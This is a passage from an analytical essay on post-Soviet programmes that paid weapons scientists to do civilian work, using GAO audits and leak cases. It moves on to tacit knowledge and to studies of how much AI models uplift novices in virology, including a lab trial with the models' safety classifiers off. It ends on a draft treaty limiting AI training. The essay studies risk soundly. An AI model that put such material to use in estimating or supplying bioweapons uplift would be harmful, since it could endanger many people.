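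Ganguli's full regression gives a smaller estimate of 1.9 extra papers in those years, on top of a baseline of 1.7. Between 1998 and 2002, recipients published 2.9 more papers, against a baseline of 1.9. The chance that a scientist was still publishing in the later period rose by 40 percentage points from a baseline of 50%. As a check, she ran the same test at a similar cutoff among scientists who all qualified for a grant, and found no jump. The published version of *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) reports the same main results: the grants more than doubled publications at the margin and induced people to stay in science, with long-lasting effects.

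These are large effects for $500. They were strongest outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer alternative jobs and funders. In Moscow, the grants had no clear effect on whether people stayed in science. The results are somewhat encouraging for programmes aimed at weapons experts, because other work was just as scarce in most of the closed cities. A small, timely payment could plausibly keep a scientist in research there when a state salary could not. The same pattern suggests that the payments would have less effect as wages recovered.

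The results on emigration are much weaker. Ganguli found no significant effect overall. Among scientists in Moscow who stayed in research, the grant cut emigration by about 32 percentage points, but a second method with a smaller sample did not confirm this result. A separate grant of $1,000 for the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists seems to have helped the team leaders emigrate, probably by keeping their work good enough to interest employers abroad. A redirection programme that makes weapons experts better known internationally could have the same effect, though most would presumably go to the West.

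The study also measures careers through publications. A scientist counts as an emigrant after publishing a paper with a foreign address, and as having left science after ceasing to publish. A physicist who joined a secret programme in Iran would stop appearing in journals, so the data would not distinguish him from one who had left science for ordinary work in Russia. Ganguli's sample also consisted mostly of basic researchers. Her work is good evidence that modest grants changed the career choices of impoverished scientists, as the incentive premise requires. But the premise also requires that the same money would have kept a weapons expert from taking a much better foreign offer, which remains an extrapolation.

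### What the auditors found

Auditors examined an easier question, whether the money reached the right people. The National Research Council's 1996 assessment of the ISTC was broadly favourable, but the centre had been funding projects for only about two years by then. In 1995 GAO had noted that scientists on the centre's projects could still spend part of their time on weapons work. GAO's most damaging audits were of the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paired former Soviet institutes with American laboratories and companies.

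GAO examined 79 projects and 15 institutes for its 1999 audit. The Department of Energy had spent $63.5 million on its programme since 1994, of which $23.7 million, or 37%, went to institutes in the former Soviet states. The rest stayed in the United States, mostly at the department's own laboratories. GAO could not establish how much of the 37% reached scientists, because the institutes first deducted overhead, taxes and other fees. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2000) reported that Russia had taxed some of the American assistance.

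The department had no way of finding out either. *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists* (Waller, 1999), a hostile article that quotes the audit at length, points out that the department required neither receipts nor payroll records from the institutes. Some programme officers told GAO that the scientists' backgrounds were irrelevant to the project's business.

GAO also found that some recipients were still working on Russia's own weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute (1999) reported that Senator Jesse Helms called it "absolutely unacceptable" to give American money to people who spent their time on poison gas and new warheads. His objection is a strong one if the programmes' purpose was disarmament. A grant that covered a laboratory's heating bill also freed roubles for its weapons work, and one that topped up a designer's pay made it easier for Russia to keep the designer.

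The programmes existed mainly to stop expertise from reaching other states. A designer who spent three days a week on Russian warheads and two on an American grant was still in Russia, which already had thousands of warheads. For the United States, one more designer at Sarov was a much smaller problem than one in Tehran. In this sense the part-time grants were reasonable, even though the funders could not check what a scientist did on the other days.

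Congress accepted some of this reasoning. From the 2000 fiscal year, it barred the Energy Department from paying anyone currently working on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them. The ban did not cover nuclear weapons designers. Congress also capped the American laboratories' share of the money at 35% and prohibited payments to scientists who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles.

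The US Department of Energy's guidance required at least 60% of the participants in every project to have Soviet-era weapons experience. Many projects did not meet that minimum, judging by an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) completed in December 2007. By then the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects, and 58 of them fell short of the minimum. Of the 6,453 participants in the 97 projects, 3,472 (54%) had not claimed any weapons experience. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals, or about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 each for those who did claim it.

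The 54% figure is less precise than it looks. GAO chose the projects it reviewed by judgement rather than at random, so the share may not hold for the whole programme. The participants also declared their own weapons experience, which their institute's director and a government ministry then certified. A scientist could gain by inventing a weapons background, but might also hide a real one out of habit or fear. In one disputed project, Pentagon auditors found that 90% of the participants had no weapons experience. Officials at the American laboratory replied that the auditors were "just plain wrong" because the Russians were under orders not to discuss their experience. GAO doubted this explanation because the payment records showed that nothing had stopped the participants from declaring their experience to the body that paid them.

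The department's eight to ten stages of review should have caught such errors, but the reviewers had very little information. Russia refused to provide the scientists' résumés, and three officials from American laboratories said that Russian law forbade them to ask about people's backgrounds. The department normally checked only the leading scientists on a project, and teams changed after approval. One proposal for research on biologically active compounds named 27 people, but 152 eventually received payments. An American official was sure that another project, worth $250,000, was employing former biological weapons scientists, until the Russian project leader told visiting GAO staff that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The department cancelled the project the same month.

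About 15% of the participants were born in 1970 or later, too young to have contributed much to a Soviet weapon. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the American money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. Senior officials at Livermore defended paying younger scientists on the ground that older colleagues pass on weapons expertise to them. That is probably true, but the defence is troubling because a programme that helps a weapons institute attract young scientists may be adding to the pool of experts it was meant to monitor, and it has no natural end.

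The department's other measure of success was jobs outside the institutes. It reported 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs, based on what companies and institutes told it in good faith, and verified none of them independently. Nearly a third, 898, were part-time, so some of the people holding them may still have worked at a weapons institute. GAO asked about several of the larger claims. One large American company had calculated its number by dividing its spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office.

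| Work | Jobs reported | What GAO learned |
|---|---|---|
| Radioisotopes, Institute of Nuclear Research and others | 350 | No more than 160 at the main institute, most of them part-time |
| Thorium reactor fuel, Kurchatov Institute and others | 510 | More than 400 depended on a separate Energy Department contract; at most 12 people were still doing related work |
| Two projects with one American company | 250 | At one of the two institutes, production had not started and nobody had moved into it |

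Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes also reported waiting between three months and a year to be paid, a serious failing in a programme that assumed they might be desperate enough to sell secrets. By 2007 fewer of them were desperate. Officials at 14 of the institutes said that salaries now arrived regularly, and one institute in Ukraine had just spent $500,000 on a renovation that included a marble foyer and a collection of fine art. The officials said there was little danger of their scientists moving to countries of concern, and they worried more about losing them to the United States and Western Europe.

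These findings only partly apply to the ISTC. The centre paid scientists directly from its early years, and by 2007 the State Department had identified institutes that no longer needed support, while the Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 of them. But it was also doubtful whether the ISTC reached the scientists it was meant to reach. In 2001 GAO found that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked, and that it had no access to those at critical institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence.

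### Known leaks and attempts

The known cases are too few to estimate how often expertise left, but they show how it could leave and whether a grant might have stopped it.

In late 1992 Russian security officers stopped several dozen missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. Many of them came from a design bureau in the Urals that built submarine-launched missiles. The episode is good evidence for the incentive premise, since a whole group of skilled people had accepted jobs in one of the world's poorest and most closed countries. It doesn't show that redirection worked, because the security officers kept the engineers at home and the ISTC did not fund its first project until more than a year later. A single engineer with a tourist visa, or one who sent drawings from home, would have been much harder to catch than this group.

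Igor Domaradskij had been a director at Obolensk, one of the main Soviet institutes for biological weapons. In a 1995 memoir, he described how he looked for work after the Soviet collapse. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a small republic within Russia, in May 1993. He reportedly got no response. A decent civilian salary might well have been enough for him. But his offers are known only because he published them, and he apparently failed to make a sale because the buyers weren't interested.

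It was especially uncertain how far the programmes reached former scientists of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. About 300 of them had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser cited in Issues in Science and Technology. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons.

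The United States had funded joint research with former biological weapons scientists since 1994, according to GAO's *Biological Weapons*, but foreign recruiters still approached them. Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, was visiting Russian biological institutes at the same time as the American journalists who reported Iranian approaches there, and he met the same scientists. He found their account unsettling. In 1998 the Pentagon began helping to secure Russian collections of dangerous microbes, partly in response to what GAO described as intensified efforts by Iran and other countries to acquire biological weapons expertise and materials. The grants did put Western scientists in a position to hear about recruitment attempts.

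The most worrying case is Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent much of his career at Chelyabinsk-70 using explosives to make tiny synthetic diamonds. From about 1996 to 2002 he worked in Iran, officially to make the same kind of diamonds. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert, whom the press identified as Danilenko, might have helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives with the precision an implosion bomb requires. Danilenko denied having worked on nuclear weapons.

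If the suspicion is right, Danilenko's case shows gaps in the programmes' reach and incentives. He had left the Russian laboratory and moved to Ukraine, so a programme that found scientists through their institutes could easily have missed him. He also already had civilian work making industrial diamonds, which is the kind of project a redirection fund would have supported, yet it used the same skill a bomb designer would want. A grant could have replaced his income from Iran, but only if someone had offered it in time and he had preferred it to Iran's money.

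Redirection was never designed to stop transfers that the Russian state approved. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia as Rogue Proliferator* (2000) argued that Russia was selling missile technology and other sensitive goods abroad "as a matter of policy", which Russian leaders regularly denied. A milder version of this concern came up in Congress after the 2007 audit. Arnaudo's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* reports that some institutes in the Energy Department's programme were also supplying technology and expertise for a nuclear power station that Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. Some lawmakers asked whether American money was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme. The project was a power station rather than a weapon, and the grants paid for other work. Still, a grant would not have stopped an engineer from going to Bushehr on official business.

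### Iraq and Libya

In 2004 the Energy Department extended its programme to Iraq and Libya, whose weapons efforts had just ended, Iraq's after the American invasion and Libya's after its government agreed to give them up. The State Department had asked for this, but Congress had not explicitly authorised work outside the former Soviet Union.

By May 2007 the department had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects, including studies of radon exposure, radioactive substances in the Baghdad watershed and salt-tolerant wheat. The war made long projects impossible, and officials at Sandia, the laboratory that ran most of the 29, acknowledged that few had any commercial prospects. The grants could give scientists some income and a foreign contact for a few months, but not the safety that a job abroad could offer and that an Iraqi scientist might have wanted most in those years.

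The Libyan programme was smaller. American officials thought that about 200 Libyan scientists had dangerous knowledge, but the Libyan government had made clear that it would keep paying them. The department therefore concentrated on converting facilities, mainly by helping the former nuclear research centre at Tajura move into desalination and water chemistry. Of the roughly $934,000 the department had spent by May 2007, about 97% went to its own laboratories and about $24,000 was spent in Libya.

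Neither case provides much evidence about proliferation. GAO reported what the department had spent and which projects it had started, but made no finding on whether the grants had changed anyone's plans. In Libya, the state's decision to keep paying salaries probably did more to reduce scientists' incentive to sell their expertise than the American projects could, at least while the state lasted.

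### Whose interests the programmes served

The Libyan accounts give reason to suspect that the programme existed partly to benefit the people running it. In *Our Own Worst Enemy?* (2011), the political scientist Sharon Weiner argued more generally that the American agencies' institutional interests shaped the programmes and often diverted them from preventing the spread of weapons expertise. Agencies tend to favour work that suits their existing missions and brings money to their own organisations, and they prefer measures of success that help them defend their next budgets.

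Much in the audits supports her. The Energy Department's laboratories received most of the early money, and they also proposed the projects and helped to review them. In 2007 the department still based its targets on a 1991 estimate of about 60,000 experts at risk, although it had acknowledged in 2006 that the number had fallen to about 35,000. A senior official told GAO that the department had widened the programme to maintain its relevance. Besides Iraq and Libya, the expansion included projects for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, an American-led effort to promote civilian nuclear power. The department dropped its requirement that an American company take part in the partnership's projects.

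Some of this has more innocent explanations. Supervising research in a closed city was expensive, and the American laboratories employed many of the few people in the West who could judge what a Russian weapons designer knew. The department also objected that Russia's economic recovery had been uneven and that many institutes remained vulnerable. It agreed with 8 of GAO's 11 recommendations but rejected the main one, to reassess whether the programme was still needed, saying it had already done so in reviews in 2004 and 2006. GAO replied that those reviews had covered several programmes together and predated the closure of the Nuclear Cities Initiative in 2006.

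A laboratory that wanted a grant for the overhead could still have used it to keep a warhead designer in Russia. Weiner's argument does more to explain why the agencies learned so little about their own results than to show that the grants failed. The agencies had good reason to count participants and jobs, which were easy to report to Congress, and much less reason to look for evidence that the threat had shrunk or that they were paying the wrong people. By 2007 Energy Department officials thought that the danger of a mass exodus had subsided and that the remaining risk was the targeted recruitment of particular experts. They were only then, thirteen years after the programme began, carrying out its first systematic analysis of which institutes posed the greatest risk.

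## Knowledge that stays in people, and how much of it AI systems can supply

People who feared that a foreign state would recruit particular experts assumed that the state could not get the same help from documents or its own scientists, and could not quickly train replacements for the experts it failed to hire. These two premises, necessity and scarcity, both depend on how much of an expert's knowledge other people can learn without the expert, and on how long it takes to pass on the rest.

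### Tacit, secret and shared knowledge

An article in Physics Today on how states learn to build nuclear weapons uses definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie of the University of Edinburgh. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This includes knowledge that nobody can write down, such as a sense of balance, but also plenty of useful knowledge that stays unwritten only because nobody has noticed it or thought it worth recording.

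Secret knowledge is explicit knowledge that somebody withholds. The guidance engineer's institute keeps its drawings in a safe, and a thief who photographs them has everything they contain. But the drawings would not give the thief what the engineer has learned from years at a test bench about which odd readings point to a bad bearing and which mean nothing. Some of the institute's knowledge is also divided among its employees. The designer, the machinist and the tester each have a part of it and know whom to ask about the rest, so a foreign state that hires only the engineer gets only the engineer's part.

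A redirection grant can keep an engineer's judgement in the country, but it does much less to protect the drawings, which any underpaid colleague could copy and sell. Issues in Science and Technology raised this possibility about former Soviet bioweapons scientists, and suggested that others might be "moonlighting by modem", advising foreign projects by e-mail or fax without leaving Russia. In either case, the buyer's gain depends on how much of the skill can be written down.

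### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s several British laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, a new type of laser that a laboratory in Quebec had built. It was not a secret weapon, and the physicists trying to copy it were competent. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the knowledge had travelled from Quebec through American laboratories to the British ones. No laboratory got the laser working from written sources alone, or with advice only from a go-between who had never built one. Even people who learned from a successful builder usually needed long contact with them.

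Collins gave an example in an interview with Physics Today. A circuit diagram shows that a large capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not that the wire between them has to be short. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work because the wire would be too long. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode and built one too.

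This is good evidence that published descriptions can leave out something essential without the writers realising it. But the missing fact about the wire fits into one sentence, so once somebody has identified it, other laboratories can read about it. Much tacit knowledge may be of this kind, in which case it makes a weapon harder to build only until someone writes it down.

Some skills have taken far longer to spread. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western scientists tried for years to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. They succeeded only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the Russians. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. Distrust probably also contributed, since a scientist who doubts a foreign result has less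 reason to keep trying to reproduce it.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the same reasoning to the bomb, using the historical record and designers' recollections. They argue that designing a warhead takes unwritten judgement, which new designers learn from experienced ones. If design work stopped and no new generation learned this judgement, it would disappear with the last designers. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying it, and in this qualified sense nuclear weapons would have been uninvented. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

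Their account of the Manhattan Project in The Independent shows how badly even excellent physicists misjudged the task. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

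But the Manhattan Project also counts against the argument. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Nobody there had designed a nuclear weapon before, so a large and brilliant team acquired the necessary tacit knowledge in little more than two years. A later team would know that a bomb was possible and have better computers and far more published physics.

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, described by Nautilus, in which it asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, at least on paper. They did not have to produce bomb material, machine parts or test a device, the steps where MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect tacit knowledge to matter most.

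Actual weapons programmes are better evidence. China tested its first bomb in 1964, four years after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers, though it had already learned a good deal from them. South Africa's own designers had built six nuclear weapons by 1989. Neither country needed to hire a foreign designer for the final stages. Physics Today raises the question of where states such as Iran found their nuclear workforce if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons designers. If these states trained their own people, paying every designer at Sarov would not have stopped them.

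A state with competent physicists can probably work out a basic design on its own, so a foreign expert mostly saves it some years and some failures. How much sooner the state gets a bomb depends on what else it is waiting for. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. Suppose a state needs eight years to produce bomb material and five to design the weapon, and does both at once. Recruiting a designer who cuts the design work to three years would not produce a bomb any sooner, but recruiting an enrichment engineer might save several years.

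By this reasoning, the Soviet specialists in producing plutonium and enriched uranium could have mattered more than the weapon designers, at least to a state that had no bomb material. The uninvention argument also conflicts with redirection, because it requires weapons skill to lapse, while the grants helped keep design teams together and, at some institutes, attract young scientists.

### Bioweapons and the size of the team

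A biological weapon needs no enrichment plant, so expertise could be a larger part of what a new programme lacks than it is for a nuclear weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), argue that Western assessments paid too much attention to equipment and published methods, and too little to the people who made them work. Living organisms vary, and a procedure that works in one laboratory can fail in another for reasons nobody recorded. Solving such problems takes experienced people who can talk freely to one another. Secret programmes tend to separate these people, which is one reason Ouagrham-Gormley gives for why some state programmes achieved little for the money they spent.

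If they are right, a state that hired five former Soviet bioweapons scientists would have gained less than Zinberg's warning implies, because it would have hired only part of a team. Layoffs would also have damaged the original capability by breaking up working relationships, even though the people who left kept their skills. The institute at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, including 28% of its scientists with doctorates, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

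State programmes, however, may be the wrong standard. They tried to produce weapons reliably and in quantities an army could use, and a terrorist might settle for much less. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that some dangerous work would need only basic laboratory skills. It objects to grouping all unwritten skills together, because people can learn some of them in weeks.

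| Laboratory skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without it |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing a failure that no document covers | Years |

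The skills in the first rows are clearly not scarce. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and no fund could pay everyone who can do routine laboratory work. The last row describes the judgement a state might have hired a veteran Soviet weapons scientist for.

People disagree about how much of this judgement a dangerous project needs. Jia and her colleagues rely mainly on their own laboratory experience, about sixty years in total, and on the large numbers of students and amateurs who do biology. This evidence shows that basic skills are common, but not that someone who has them could finish a long and difficult project. Jia and her colleagues work for SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from AI, so they have an interest in people taking the danger seriously, though this doesn't make them wrong.

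### Teaching without leaving home

A scientist can pass on tacit knowledge by teaching, without emigrating, selling a document or giving up a grant. Parrish and Robinson (2000), in *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*, called this "brain drain through training". They argued that in the late 1990s the main concern began to shift from Soviet experts moving abroad to foreign engineers coming to study with them.

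Their clearest case is the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg, where Iranian students were taking a training programme. The United States protested repeatedly that the students were learning missile technology. In July 1998 Russia's security service closed the programme on grounds of national security. Western sources had also accused the Bauman university in Moscow of training Iranian missile specialists. Researchers who spoke to faculty there in September 1999 found that the faculty understood nonproliferation poorly. None of the major technical universities in the former Soviet states taught a curriculum on export controls.

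Parrish and Robinson show that the Iranian students had an opportunity to acquire weapons knowledge, but not how much they learned or what they did with it afterwards. A lecturer who knows little about export controls may not have broken any. Their evidence does show a gap in the redirection programmes. The ISTC and its sister programmes mostly funded research institutes and had apparently not targeted technical universities. A grant to a lecturer would not have solved the problem, because he could have done civilian research and still taught missile guidance. Ball and Gerber's survey would have missed him too, since it asked scientists whether they would consider moving abroad.

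Teaching weakens the assumption that expertise is rival, meaning that one country can gain it only if another loses it, because the guidance engineer keeps the skill he passes on to foreign students. Once those students go home, their country has gained engineers without any leaving Russia, so keeping the original engineer in the Urals achieves very little.

Expertise passes slowly from one person to another, which helps protect the redirection programmes. Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, explains that export-control law distinguishes technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, from technical assistance, such as training and consulting, and warns that either kind of transfer needs to happen only once. This is true of a blueprint, but a guidance engineer cannot pass on ten years of experience in one lesson. Students need equipment and supervised practice, and a university course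 is more likely to teach them general engineering than the judgement of someone who has worked on a missile.

Collins's laser study suggests a further limit, since people who had only heard how to build the laser could not teach others to build it. If weapons skills work the same way, students cannot become useful teachers until they have done the work themselves. Suppose an expert can train four people in five years, and each then needs five years of practice before teaching. After ten years the expert will have trained eight people, and the first four will only just be ready to teach. In that time a government could notice the course and close it, as Russia did in St Petersburg.

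### Written tests of AI systems

Someone who asks an AI chatbot for technical advice is in much the same position as a weapons programme that consults a paid scientist by modem. In both cases the advice arrives mainly as text, and the adviser cannot give hands-on training. The chatbot, however, can advise many people at once. If its advice is as good as the scientist's, a state no longer needs to hire the scientist for remote advice.

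AI models can do better than virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1% on average, while the best AI model in the original study scored 43.8%. That model, OpenAI's o3, did better than 94% of the virologists, according to a researcher behind a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that newer models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists.

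These results suggest that much of the experts' judgement was unwritten only in the weaker sense, since the models could have learned it from text or worked it out from other written material. But the test leaves out a large part of the job. Its questions describe the problem clearly, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or even notice that something has gone wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift by giving 57 biology novices written and computer-based tasks, with access either to several AI models and the internet or to the internet alone. The novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, although the experts could not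 use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. On the virology test, novices with AI scored only 28%, according to Hindustan Times. So the expertise was available, but many novices failed to get it out of the models or to recognise it when they did. About 90% of the participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty, so refusals were probably not the main reason.

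### A randomised trial in the laboratory

The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

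Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group did numerically better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but chance could plausibly explain even this gap (P = 0.059).

Only nine people completed the central tasks, too few for the main comparison to show much. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a fairly large benefit.

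Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a modest harm, no effect and more than a doubling, but it makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, at least for novices on tasks like these. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Because this analysis was not planned in advance, it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with more successes.

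The participants' experience is consistent with a small effect. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how to hold an instrument and what healthy cells look like. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet users became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

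The organisers made the work easier than it would be for a real novice by supplying the laboratory and materials and simplifying some of the tasks. But the work was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for help. The trial did not directly test what a hostile group with more time, or a trained scientist, could do.

### What held the novices back

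A novice with an AI adviser may fail because the advice was wrong or because they lacked the manual skill to follow it. The trial's main result fits either explanation. Better models could quickly fix bad advice but will do little for a lack of manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate the two by going back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on one task that began with planning and ended with bench work. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have stopped most of them. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 people had started the bench work with a plan that could have worked.

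Twelve of the 29 people who started with a workable plan succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% of all 56. The planning errors probably had a smaller effect than this comparison implies, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, the reanalysis seriously challenges the view that tacit knowledge explains the trial's result. The models used in the trial often gave incorrect advice. The authors found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and expect future trials to find more uplift.

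Newer models still make many other mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI systems can produce complete plans for a common type of laboratory work. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed all ten attempts at 14 of 50 planning tasks. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, so a novice could not tell them from good ones, though an experienced biologist might correct the error in minutes. For now, AI systems can replace some of what an expert knows, but they also make it more useful to have an expert nearby.

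### Newer trials and the developers' judgements

Trials of people using 2026 models are still few and small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the developer ran before releasing Beam. Novices used either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan relating to a dangerous virus, and Reflection assessed the plans against a list of 14 elements. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped the novices.

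That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support. The sample was small, and one participant's result was far from the others, as Reflection acknowledges. Comparing two models is also a better test of whether one is more dangerous than of whether both are safe. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, which should be more informative.

Other developers have acted on a different standard. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. A developer can reach that judgement from written tests alone, without a trial that shows uplift. Taking precautions on that basis is sensible when the risk is mass casualties, but it does not show that the models had already given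 novices this ability.

Uplift in a trial does not translate directly into attacks, either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Such forecasts are informed guesses. For the original trial, experts and skilled forecasters in the same project had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, far more than did.

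The evidence is thinner for chemical weapons. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Such a list replaces some of a chemist's knowledge, but it does not show that anyone could make the substances, and a state would not need it for well-known chemical weapons.

### The buyer the trials leave out

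Nearly all of this research is about whether AI could turn a novice into a threat. Redirection was meant mainly to keep weapons scientists from working for states that had laboratories and trained scientists but lacked some particular experience. Microbiologists in such a state already know how to work at a bench and can recognise many of the errors that made the novices fail in the Active Site trial. They might once have wanted a Soviet veteran's help with unusual failures, and the virology test measures a similar ability to solve such problems.

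Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They think experts will gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. States may gain proportionally less because they can already do so much, but even a small improvement could matter more in a programme with its own specialists and equipment. These expectations are reasonable, but the effects have not been measured.

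Machines may also take over some of the manual work. In three laboratory experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. A state or a company is more likely to have such equipment than someone working alone. The equipment would reduce the value of both experienced technicians and the scientists who advise them.

A fairer test of the necessity premise would give trained microbiologists a difficult but harmless project outside their speciality. One group would have an AI system, another an experienced human adviser, and a third neither. If the AI group did as well as the group with the human adviser, a grant that kept such an adviser in his home country would no longer deprive a foreign programme of much, even if he fully complied with the grant's terms.

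## Paying AI researchers to do other work

If the AI systems that researchers build are dangerous in themselves, those researchers pose a problem comparable to that of the post-Soviet weapons scientists. The most direct proposal for redirecting them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the training of AI systems, inspects large clusters of AI chips and stops some kinds of research. The commentary on the draft cites the ISTC as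 a precedent for dealing with the researchers who would have to stop.

### What Article VIII would restrict

A limit on training would not hold for long by itself, because better methods let developers build an equally capable system with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. Their draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, but it would leave a cluster of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After four years of progress at the estimated rate, the same result would take 1/81 as much computation (1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3), and the cluster could finish in about nine days.

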